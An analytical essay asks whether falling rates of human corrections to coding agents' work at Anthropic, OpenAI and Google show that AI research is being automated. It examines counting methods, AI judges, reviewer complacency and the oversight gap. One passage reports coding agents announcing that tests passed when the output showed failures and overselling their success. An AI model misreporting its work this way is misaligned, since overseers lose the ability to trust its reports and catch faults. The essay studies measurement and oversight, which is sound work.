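# Do falling human corrections to AI-written code measure the automation of AI research?

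## The reported decline in corrections and what is inferred from it

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building AI systems: deciding what to try, writing the code, training the models and working out what the results mean. Since 2025 the leading AI companies have handed a growing part of this work to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps on a person's instruction. "AI R&D automation" means the share of the work that AI does in place of people. That share is hard to measure directly, so companies publish indirect signs of it, such as how often their staff have to correct the agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both reported in 2026 that agents were finishing more of their tasks without human help than a few months earlier. Both offered this as part of the evidence that AI is speeding up their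 own research.

A correction requires an agent to make a mistake and a person to notice it and act on it. The number of corrections can therefore fall because agents have improved, but also because people notice fewer mistakes, let more of them pass, or assign different work. How well the decline measures the automation of AI research depends on which of these is happening and on how much of that research consists of writing working code.

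### How code gets into a shared codebase

A software company builds its programs from a shared codebase. In a session with a coding agent, a person describes a task, and the agent opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the program or its tests, reads the error messages and tries again, for anywhere from minutes to many hours. The person can watch and interrupt with a new instruction, take over and finish the job by hand, or leave and come back for the result.

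If the result looks usable, the agent or the person opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase that others can review before it takes effect. Automatic tests usually run on it, and a reviewer, typically a colleague, reads it and then approves it, asks for changes or rejects it. Merging the pull request adds the change to the shared codebase, where other people's work will come to depend on it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge.

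People can make corrections at any of these points. A correction is any human act that changes, redirects, replaces or rejects an agent's work because it was not good enough. The correction rate is the share of agent sessions, or of AI-written changes, with a recorded correction. A fault that passes review is an escaped defect, whether or not anyone finds it later.

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a run at Google in which the company's Gemini 4 Argon model looked for slow code in an open-source toolkit for building agents. The toolkit has roughly 205,000 lines of code and nearly 17,000 unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a piece of code behaves as it should. The agent worked unattended for eleven hours. Two of its optimizations passed human review and went into the codebase, where they cut one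 preparation step by about 40% in long sessions and made the toolkit load 21% faster. A count of interruptions during the session would be zero, even though the engineers rejected four of the six proposed optimizations.

### What AI R&D consists of, and why people want to know how much of it is automated

Anthropic divides the building of a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next. OpenAI uses a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Coding agents fit most obviously into the build phase, though they also monitor training runs and help researchers find out why experiments have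 failed. A correction rate for code is therefore primarily evidence about engineering, but people use it to draw conclusions about the whole process.

Much of the interest in that claim comes from the idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors, which then do the same. Anthropic expects that the pace of progress would then depend on computing power rather than the number of human researchers. To predict when AI progress might speed up sharply, forecasters therefore need some idea of how much of the research AI already does. Some people hope that RSI would bring a breakthrough in alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. But many safety experts fear that alignment would fall behind other capabilities and that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges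 that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

Governments have a more practical reason to ask. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) argues that they may otherwise fail to recognise new threats, such as in weapon development or cyberattacks, and intervene too late. It treats the point at which AI agents gain strong autonomous research and engineering abilities as a natural deadline for having safety, security and governance measures ready. This deadline is of little use to a government that cannot tell how near it is. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D through international coordination. One reason they gave was that the companies were close to automating it fully. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, an assessment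 of the letter by the Washington think tank IFP, found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far this would accelerate AI capabilities and what risks would follow.

Informed observers disagree about what the use of AI inside the companies means. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some who take it as evidence that full automation is on the way and others who see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The usual kinds of evidence do not settle the disagreement. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed them in July and found weaknesses in each. A few good benchmarks, or standard tests, of AI R&D skill exist, but most include no human score for comparison, or only one taken at 8 or 40 hours, and their problems often do not resemble frontier work.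 An agent might do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve training methods that specialists have already optimized heavily. Studies of uplift, meaning how many times more people achieve with AI than without it, would be better in principle, but accurate experiments are very difficult to run, so some of the evidence has to come from researchers' own estimates.

Correction records are appealing because they come from real work on frontier systems, accumulate month after month, and can be collected without taking away researchers' tools.

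### The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's findings

In June 2026 Anthropic published the best-known statement of the trend, *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It reports that by May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Favaro and Clark then ask whether this code is any good, which they split into whether it works and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. As evidence that it works, they report that the rate at which staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude in the middle of a task had declined steadily over the previous year, including on the most complex and open-ended work.

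They give no figure for the correction rate. Instead, they chart session success for six successive models on trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended tasks. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly accomplished what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, which implies about 26% in November 2025. These tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer does not know in advance what the answer will look like. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates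 that the same job would ordinarily take two to three days.

A session can fail because the agent made no progress and the user gave up without correcting anything, so the 76% success rate cannot be used to estimate how often staff stepped in. The judge is also a model from the same family as the agent, and Anthropic does not report how the judge's verdicts compare with those of the engineers who ran the sessions. The company does warn that changes in workload can move the success rate in the short term.

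OpenAI published its first figures on September 6 in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The company used an AI agent to classify whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and it grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. From January to July, success generally rose across the groups. However, a task could count as a success even if a person had helped. Over the last six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI concluded that agents still required significant steering, especially on more complex work. Some of that steering may not have been correction, since a researcher might step in to supply a file name when the agent has made no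 mistake.

In November OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which used an updated method and reported how often agents succeeded *without* intervention. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Because the method changed, these figures cannot be combined with the September ones into a longer series. OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise cannot be attributed to better agents alone. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without intervention in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. A modest shift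 of work from the second task to the first would therefore raise the overall success rate even if the agents did not improve.

Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 35% are not directly comparable, so they do not show that Claude needs far less help. Anthropic grades its tasks by how open-ended they are and OpenAI by estimated human time, and a very open-ended task can still be short. Each company also uses its own AI judge. The two companies' series do change in the same direction.

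Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) offers a different type of evidence. It reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D, but also that some components are being automated while humans remain involved. Engineers are involved whether they rewrite half of a faulty change or add a few lines to a sound one, so their continued involvement does not show how often the agents' work was wrong.

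### The inference in four premises

None of these numbers measures automated research by itself. Inferring a rise in AI R&D automation from a fall in corrections requires four assumptions.

Premise 1: The count captures the corrections that people make.

Premise 2: Reviewers find faults as well as they did before.

Premise 3: The work that people give to AI has not become easier to get right.

Premise 4: Code that needs less correction means that more of AI research is automated.

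Conclusion: A falling correction rate shows that AI is automating more of AI research.

If the count is complete, a fall in recorded corrections is a fall in real ones. If people are also checking as well as before, fewer corrections mean fewer faults in the code. If the tasks have not become easier either, the improvement is due to the agents. These premises support a conclusion only about the quality of AI-written code, and Premise 4 is needed to extend it to research. A critic who rejects Premise 4 can therefore accept the earlier premises and still deny that research is being automated. Anyone who doubts that people are checking properly has no reason yet to believe that the code is better, even if they accept Premise 4.

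There are good arguments for each step. In support of the count's completeness, the companies' classifiers judge the sessions directly, so the result does not depend on engineers remembering their corrections. Anthropic's category is also broad and includes redirecting the agent and taking over from it, as well as outright correction.

The people who supervise these agents are specialists with good reason to check the code carefully. Bad code can crash a training run or spoil an experiment, and the person who let it through may well lose a week of work. Anthropic's automated reviewer might also have made checking stricter. When the company ran it on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before release. If more faults are now found and corrections still fall, the fall understates how much the code has improved. But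 the reviewer can also lower the count of human corrections by catching faults before a person does.

The companies have controlled most carefully for the difficulty of the work. Both sort tasks by difficulty before comparing success rates, and both found that success rose in the harder groups too. OpenAI adds that its researchers now delegate higher-level and longer tasks more often. If agents are getting harder work and still need less help, the change in the work cannot explain the trend. Sorting by difficulty is the right kind of control, but it is coarse. A four-hour job of watching a training run and a four-hour job of writing code for serving models fall into the same group, though such jobs can be very different, judging by the 79% and 25% figures.

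Carelessness alone is also unlikely to explain a change as large as the one Anthropic reports. On its open-ended tasks, the share of sessions that were not clear successes fell by roughly two thirds, from about 74% to 24%. If the agents had not improved at all and people had simply become careless, they would have had to let pass about two thirds of the failures they used to act on, and the Claude judge would have had to count every one of those sessions as a clear success. OpenAI's November figures are weaker evidence against carelessness. On tasks of two to four hours, the share that failed or needed a human fell by about 30%, from 77% to 54%, and on longer tasks it fell by about 25%. A change in what researchers delegate, together with a little less vigilance, could account for much of that.

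Anthropic connects code to research with an argument about how AI progress happens. Ideas as significant as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, people mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. An agent that can fix and retry without help is then doing much of the work that advances the field, even if people still choose the problems. Favaro and Clark argue that progress would accelerate even if Claude never acquired good research judgment, because people would spend most of their time on the small fraction of the work that consists of setting directions, and each person would steer far more work than before.

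Neither company makes the full argument set out here. Anthropic uses the falling rate of corrections to support the limited claim that Claude writes code that works, and uses that claim in a longer argument about progress towards recursive self-improvement. In the same article, Anthropic concedes that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals and that human review has become a bottleneck. OpenAI presents its success rates alongside figures on experiments and agent use, and says that together they are consistent with the impression of many of its staff that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. It adds that overall progress will probably not keep up with the individual metrics. In the September report, it also announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks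 under human direction.

Readers outside the companies tend to draw these inferences more quickly. Fortune called the September post an unusually granular picture of how far OpenAI had automated AI research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) noted that better choices about what to delegate might explain part of the November rise, then described how more reliable agents could shorten the path from an idea to a useful result and then help build even better agents. The newsletter also covered two attempts to gauge the automation of AI research without counting corrections, an Anthropic index of how much R&D work Claude leads and an outside assessment of Anthropic by METR. Google's report complicates any automatic inference from code to research, since it finds that AI is automating some components of AI R&D but finds no significant acceleration of the whole.

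The inference may soon matter for regulation too. OpenAI has proposed that it and other companies be required to track their progress towards RSI publicly. Success and intervention rates would be obvious measures to report, because companies already collect them. A regulator relying on these rates would need to know whether they had changed because a company's agents had improved or because its engineers were reading the code less closely.

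## What counts as a correction and what a falling rate leaves open

Suppose an agent writes the code that saves a model's progress during training, but mistakenly makes each save overwrite the last. An engineer who notices in time can stop the agent mid-task. If the agent has already finished, the engineer can tell it what is wrong and have it try again, fix the line by hand, or take over the job. If the engineer misses the mistake, a reviewer may comment on the pull request or reject it. If the reviewer misses it too, a training run may crash a week later, and a colleague will fix the code in a new pull request. The records would differ in each of these seven cases, even though the agent made the same mistake.

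Anthropic says its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often mid-task, but this covers only the first four. If people leave more problems to reviewers or later fixes, that rate will fall even though they correct as much in total as before. Premise 1, that the count captures the corrections people make, would then be false.

### One set of sessions, several correction rates

The same set of agent sessions can have a correction rate below 5% or about 50%, depending on whether typed objections count or only interruptions do. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They sorted users' typed objections into corrections, which redirect the agent or supply something it lacked; rejections, which refuse or undo its work; and reports that the result is broken. They counted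 interruptions separately. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and typed an objection in 45.7%, where a turn is one user message and the work the agent does in response.

Tracking the code itself gives different numbers. About 59% of the lines that agents wrote survived into the version the user saved to the project. Users deleted about 30%, and the agents overwrote another 8%, typically because the user had told them to redo something. People rewrote the remaining 3% or so by hand. A company that counted only hand edits would miss most of the code its engineers decided not to keep.

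These measures also show different trends. From January to September 2026, the shares of turns with an interruption or an objection stayed roughly level. But the share of agent-written code that survived rose from 44% in the dataset's first release in April to 59% in September. Some of that gain may come from a change in the sample, which grew from 205 to 707 projects while Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Even so, a company could have reported clear progress or none from the same logs, depending on the measure it chose.

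A correction rate also needs a denominator. *When AI builds itself* gave no figure for corrections, but four months earlier Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had reported one per session. In the company's internal Claude Code sessions, the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The number of interventions per session depends on how often the agent hands its work back. If an agent hands work back ten times in a session and the user objects to half of the results, there are five interventions. If it later does the same work in six longer stretches and the user still objects to half, there are three. The user steps in less often for the same work, which is a gain, but is no more likely to be satisfied with each result.

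A change in users' habits can also raise the rate, as Anthropic's data on its wider user base show. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without asking permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the higher interruption rate reflects more trust in the agent.

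The definition of AI-written code can also exclude corrections from the count. Engineering Enablement's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) uses developers' own estimates from more than 400 companies and defines AI-authored code as code that AI generated "without major human rewrites". An agent's work therefore stops being AI-authored once a developer has rewritten most of it, so a correction rate for AI-authored code would leave out the most heavily corrected work. The newsletter also found that the median pull request had grown from 44 to 72 lines in a year, so corrections per line could fall even if corrections per pull request did not.

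### Corrections that move elsewhere

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building a software product under a rule that people would write none of the code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all of it, including the tests and documentation. The team made no hand edits because its rule forbade them, so their absence is not evidence of how good Codex was. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth as long as writing the code by hand would have, which is much better evidence of Codex's ability.

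People on such a team still put in effort, but they do it earlier. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes the guides and automatic checks around an agent as an attempt to make explicit what experienced developers know. An engineer who has corrected the same mistake twenty times can lower the correction rate and save work by writing one rule against it. But the rate also falls when an engineer spends an hour on detailed instructions to avoid an hour of corrections, which saves no time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a similar change in his own job to MIT Technology Review, according to Hvylya's *Nobody really edits code anymore*. He said that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore" and that people instead manage a group of Codex agents.

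Other corrections pass from people to machines. Codex reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI, and Anthropic has a similar Claude reviewer. In one seven-hour run at OpenAI, Codex worked on tests for more than 200 turns to produce a change of roughly 500 lines. If an AI reviewer sends back 20 of 30 faulty changes before any person looks at them, human corrections fall by up to two thirds, even though the coding agent makes as many mistakes as before. Such a fall is quite good evidence of automation, because AI now does some of the checking that people used to do, but it is poor evidence that agents write better first drafts.

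Corrections can also move into later work. If a team merges code quickly and repairs it afterwards, it will record each repair as a new task, which an agent may well carry out. The faulty change and its repair then appear as two successful sessions.

Work that people give up on may leave no record. The logs that Baumann and colleagues collected reach the public project only when the user saves some of the work, so sessions whose output is all thrown away are missing. An AI judge gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. If abandoned sessions missing from the logs made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the true average would be about 59. A company with complete logs can avoid this problem, but it still has to decide whether an engineer who closed the window was satisfied or had given up.

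### Corrections of code that was not faulty

Some of what companies count as correction has nothing to do with faults in the AI's work. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5%, the user had changed their requirements.

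Baumann and colleagues' classifier has the same difficulty. Its instructions treat a message like "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction, even though the agent did nothing wrong, but treat a request to turn a button blue as ordinary progress. The two are hard to tell apart, particularly because the most common type of user in the dataset was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects the details of how the agent carries it out. Users objected most often, in 74% of prompts, in two groups of tasks, one of which was work on user interfaces, where much depends on taste.

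Corrections that reflect users' taste can hide an improvement in the agent or give the appearance of one. Suppose users make 50 corrections per 100 changes, 30 to fix faults and 20 to suit their taste. If the agent then makes half as many faults, the total falls to 35, a drop of only 30%. If instead the agent stays the same and users stop caring how the code is laid out, the total falls further, to 30.

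In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) avoid sorting the messages. They replay recorded sessions with a new agent and a simulated user, and multiply the share of goals that the agent meets by (*n*₁ + 1)/(*n*₂ + 1), where *n*₁ is the number of messages that the real user sent after the opening request and *n*₂ is the number that the simulated user sends. An agent that meets every goal but needs nine messages where the original needed four scores 50%. The score counts all steering against the agent, whether or not the agent was at fault, so it is closer to a measure of human effort than of faulty code. It also depends on a realistic simulated user, and in about half of the replays the simulated user asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

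### What an AI judge can and cannot see

Anthropic and OpenAI use AI judges that have access to what the user typed and what the agent did, but not to what the user thought of the result or later did with it. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, acknowledges that it cannot determine whether people later used or discarded the code.

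Users often don't say when an AI's response has failed them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had AI models annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. In 79% of those that had gone wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.89% contained any feedback. They note that people tend to give detailed feedback only when they expect it to be worth the effort. These figures are too pessimistic for coding agents. Potts and Sudhof's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and most consisted of one question and one answer. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign of a problem fell to 50%. Engineers also have to run the code, and the users in Baumann and colleagues' data objected to about half of what they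 got. But an AI judge can count only the objections that users voice, so its count still depends on how willing they are to object.

Even when users do object, the AI model labelling their messages can misread them. Two people who independently labelled 90 messages from Baumann and colleagues' sessions agreed 94% of the time on whether the user was objecting. The model that labelled the full dataset matched the human verdict on 79% of a test set of 100. The most accurate model the researchers tried matched it on 83%, but would have cost much more to run. Even people had difficulty judging whether a whole session had succeeded. Their scores had an agreement coefficient of only 0.50, where 1 would be perfect.

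A judge that makes errors at a constant rate will understate a fall in objections. Suppose it misses 20% of real objections and wrongly flags 20% of ordinary messages. If the true share of objections falls from 50% to 30%, the judge will report a fall from 50% to 38%. The greater danger is that the error rates change, which could exaggerate the fall. This might happen because users complain less or because newer agents describe their failures more persuasively.

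There is some evidence for the second possibility. *AgentLens* (2026) summarises 32 reviews of a coding agent's sessions, half of which found inaccurate, exaggerated or poorly supported statements about the state of the work. The agent sometimes announced that tests had passed when the output showed failures. A judge that relied on the agent's closing summary would count these as successes. Such behaviour may be much rarer in ordinary use, since Baumann and colleagues cite a separate analysis that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of the public sessions. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examines a harder problem, in which the agent finishes normally and produces tidy code that fixes the wrong thing. The same model often arrives at the same wrong fix on repeated attempts, so it has misunderstood the task consistently, and a judge from the same family of models might misunderstand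 it too.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the information it has. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared several kinds of rating with a mostly automatic check of whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. Of the conversations that a panel of three people rated as satisfactory, 57.5% had failed, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample, so the panel's ratings did not predict success. An AI judge that could see the customer's goal and the agent's actions did much better. On a larger set of conversations with a failure rate of 40%, only 20% of those it accepted had failed. Its ranking of 25 agents also closely matched the ranking by actual success, but between agents of nearly equal ability it preferred the worse one 31% of the time. If coding sessions behave similarly, a judge can probably be trusted to detect a rise as large as Anthropic's 50 percentage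 points, but much less to detect a difference of a few points between successive models.

Results from other tasks fit this pattern. An AI judge can agree almost perfectly with people when it has explicit notes on what a correct result must contain. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reported agreement coefficients of 0.84 to 0.92 in this setting, although it counted ambiguous cases as agreement. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement on narrow questions, such as which files an agent had read. Judges did poorly at assessing whether an agent had followed its instructions over a long session, which is closer to what the companies need to know. They can also be too strict. In *LMR-BENCH* (2025), where agents reproduced code from language-model research, nearly all the disagreements were over solutions that people accepted and the AI judge rejected.

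Judging errors in both directions may cancel out in the total. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer. Human judges and an AI judge each passed 29 of 245 cases, but only 22 cases passed with both. The matching totals are reassuring for a company that wants only a rate, provided the errors keep cancelling out as its agents and users change.

How unclear cases are counted can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, users with at least intermediate expertise achieved at least partial success in 91–92% of sessions. Only 28–33% met the stricter standard of verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic's success rate in *When AI builds itself* counts doubtful sessions against Claude, whereas OpenAI's September figures leave them out.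 Suppose that 50 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. If the uncertain sessions are left out, the success rate is 50 out of 70, or 71%. Suppose also that ten of the failures were clear only because someone tried the code and complained. If people stop trying the code, those ten become uncertain and drop out, and the success rate rises to 50 out of 60, or 83%, even though the agents and their work have not changed.

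### Three ways to halve the correction rate

Even a perfect count of corrections would leave open why they had fallen. To see why, sort the changes that agents write into classes of task, such as easy and hard. For each class *k*, let *w* be its share of all changes, *f* its fault rate, meaning the share of changes that contain something a competent and attentive reviewer would want corrected, and *c* its catch rate, meaning the share of those faulty changes that reviewers notice and correct before merging. Then:

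correction rate = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *f*ₖ · *c*ₖ

escaped-defect rate = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *f*ₖ · (1 − *c*ₖ)

The two rates add up to the share of all changes that are faulty. A company that records corrections sees only the first rate. That rate can fall because agents make fewer mistakes (*f*), because reviewers catch fewer of them (*c*), or because a larger share of the work is of a kind that rarely goes wrong (*w*).

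Suppose agents write 100 changes, half of them easy and half hard. They get 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones wrong, so 5 + 35 = 40 are faulty. Reviewers catch 75% of these, so they correct 30 and miss 10. A year later they correct only 15, and at least three explanations fit that drop.

In Story A, the model has improved. Fault rates have halved to 5% and 35%, so 20 changes are faulty. Reviewers still catch 75% of them and miss 5.

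In Story B, checking has weakened. The agents make as many mistakes as before, but reviewers now catch only 15 of the 40 faulty changes (37.5%) and miss the other 25.

In Story C the work has become easier because the share of easy tasks has risen from one half to five sixths. Fault rates for easy and hard tasks are still 10% and 70%, and reviewers are as careful as before. About 8 easy changes and 12 hard ones are faulty, and reviewers miss 5 of these 20.

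| | Faulty changes per 100 | Share caught | Corrected | Escaped | Corrected per 100 hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 75% | 30 | 10 | 52.5 |
| Story A: better model | 20 | 75% | 15 | 5 | 26.25 |
| Story B: weaker checking | 40 | 37.5% | 15 | 25 | 26.25 |
| Story C: easier work | 20 | 75% | 15 | 5 | 52.5 |

The number of escaped defects distinguishes Story B from the other two, but it is the same in A and C. Distinguishing A from C requires comparing changes of the same difficulty. Reviewers correct half as many of the hard changes in Story A, but just as many as before in Story C. This comparison can't distinguish A from B, because corrections of hard changes fall by the same amount whether the model improves or checking weakens. The rise in success within Anthropic's and OpenAI's harder groups of tasks therefore cannot by itself rule out weaker checking.

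The explanations can also combine. If the agents improve until 30 changes are faulty and reviewers catch half of them, there are again 15 corrections. The other 15 defects escape, which is more than at the start even though the agents have improved.

Corrections can also move to a place where nobody counts them. If half of the original 30 do, the company records 15, although 40 changes are still faulty and 10 still escape. Better instructions are harder to detect because they prevent faults. If engineers spend more time explaining what they want and this halves the number of faulty changes, every figure in the table matches Story A, even with the same model. To distinguish this case from Story A, the company would need to record how much time people spend on instructions as well as on corrections.

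Baumann and colleagues' data include a possible case of fewer rejections without better code. In what they call vibe coding, where the agent writes more than 99% of the code that the user saves, 65% of the agent's lines survive, compared with 56% when the user also writes some of the code. They note that the higher survival rate may reflect better output or less scrutiny. A security scanner flagged about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the vibe-coded work, which suggests that better output isn't the whole explanation. This evidence is not conclusive, because the projects may differ and one scanner rule produced a third of all its flags.

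### Delegated work and competent work

If an AI lab stopped reviewing its agents' code and merged every change unread, its correction rate would fall to zero even though the agents had not changed. The catch rate in the formula would be zero for every class of task, so all 40 faulty changes in every 100 would be merged uncorrected.

In one sense, this lab has automated more of its research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines automation as the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, whether or not AI does them well. People have stopped reviewing, which also raises AI's share of the work even though AI has not taken over the reviewing. The lab has delegated more work without any evidence that AI can do it competently.

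Which of these matters depends on the reason for asking. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will speed up research needs to know about competence, because faults that go unnoticed ruin experiments and eventually have to be repaired. Some of the human work that the lab saved tonight will therefore come back later as debugging. A regulator worried about control has reason to care about delegation itself. Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap", and they note that there is little data on how often AI's errors escape human review. The imagined lab needs as much oversight as before but no longer gets any, so the gap has widened overnight even though the correction rate now looks perfect.

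The correction rate does measure how far people have stopped repairing and redirecting the agents' work. This is one kind of automation, and a real change in how a lab operates, whatever the quality of the code. But the rate measures delegation incompletely, because checking takes time even when there is nothing to correct. A second lab might have agents that make almost no mistakes and engineers who still read every line. Its correction rate would also be close to zero, but its engineers could be spending most of their day on review.

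## Why people catch fewer faults in a reliable machine's work

Premise 2 is that reviewers find faults as well as they did before. Suppose an engineer reads a coding agent's work line by line in its first month, when half of it is broken, and skims it a year later, when nearly all of it runs. The engineer now catches a smaller share of the faults because the agent has improved. Psychologists have studied this problem in cockpits, control rooms and X-ray screening, and their experiments give some idea of how large the drop can be.

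### Automation bias and complacency

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how engineers in industrial plants automate a task because a machine does it more reliably than a person, then keep the person on to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and the skills they would need in an emergency fade without use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) applies her argument to AI labs, where agents now write code faster than people can review it.

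Later researchers distinguished two ways this kind of supervision fails. Complacency is monitoring a machine less closely when it has usually been right. For example, an engineer might stop opening the logs of a training run because the agent watching it has never missed a crash. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The engineer may open the log and see a failed test, but still approve the change because the agent described the failure as a harmless glitch in its summary. More time for review would help with complacency, but it might do little for automation bias, because the engineer already had the evidence.

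In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants carried out a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it made two kinds of error: they missed events that it failed to announce, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

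Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both problems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency appears when people are doing several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the machine for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not eliminate it, so even expert staff at an AI lab may stop checking carefully. Parasuraman and Riley had earlier listed workload and the machine's reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. Both tend to rise as agents improve and each engineer runs several of them.

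Developers report some of this extra load. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed developers about how programming with AI compares to programming without it. They said that with AI they switched between tasks more and lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. They also said they reviewed fewer pull requests and spent much less time stepping through code with a debugger. These are only impressions, and the respondents said they found and fixed bugs about as often with AI as without it.

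### The low-prevalence effect

People can also miss more faults even when they check every item. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which also lists replications with road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

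In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 test mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. About 1% of all the cases in that workload showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test set. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic were found by all six. Most other differences between the clinic and the laboratory should have helped the radiologists find more cancers in the clinic, where they believed they were looking at real patients.

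In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people become much more reluctant to say that they have found one, but there was no consistent sign that people become worse at telling targets from everything else. Other experiments suggest that people also stop searching sooner. A code reviewer might similarly assume that a good agent had a reason for an odd line, or approve a long change after reading the first few files.

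Code can therefore improve while reviewers get worse at catching its faults. In the earlier example, reviewers corrected 30 of 40 faulty changes and missed 10. Suppose the number of faulty changes halves to 20, and the catch rate falls by the same proportion as in Wolfe's experiment, from 75% to about 56%. Reviewers now correct 11 and miss 9. Corrections have fallen by more than 60%, although faulty changes have fallen by only half, and reviewers miss almost as many as before. The company would overestimate how much its agents had improved.

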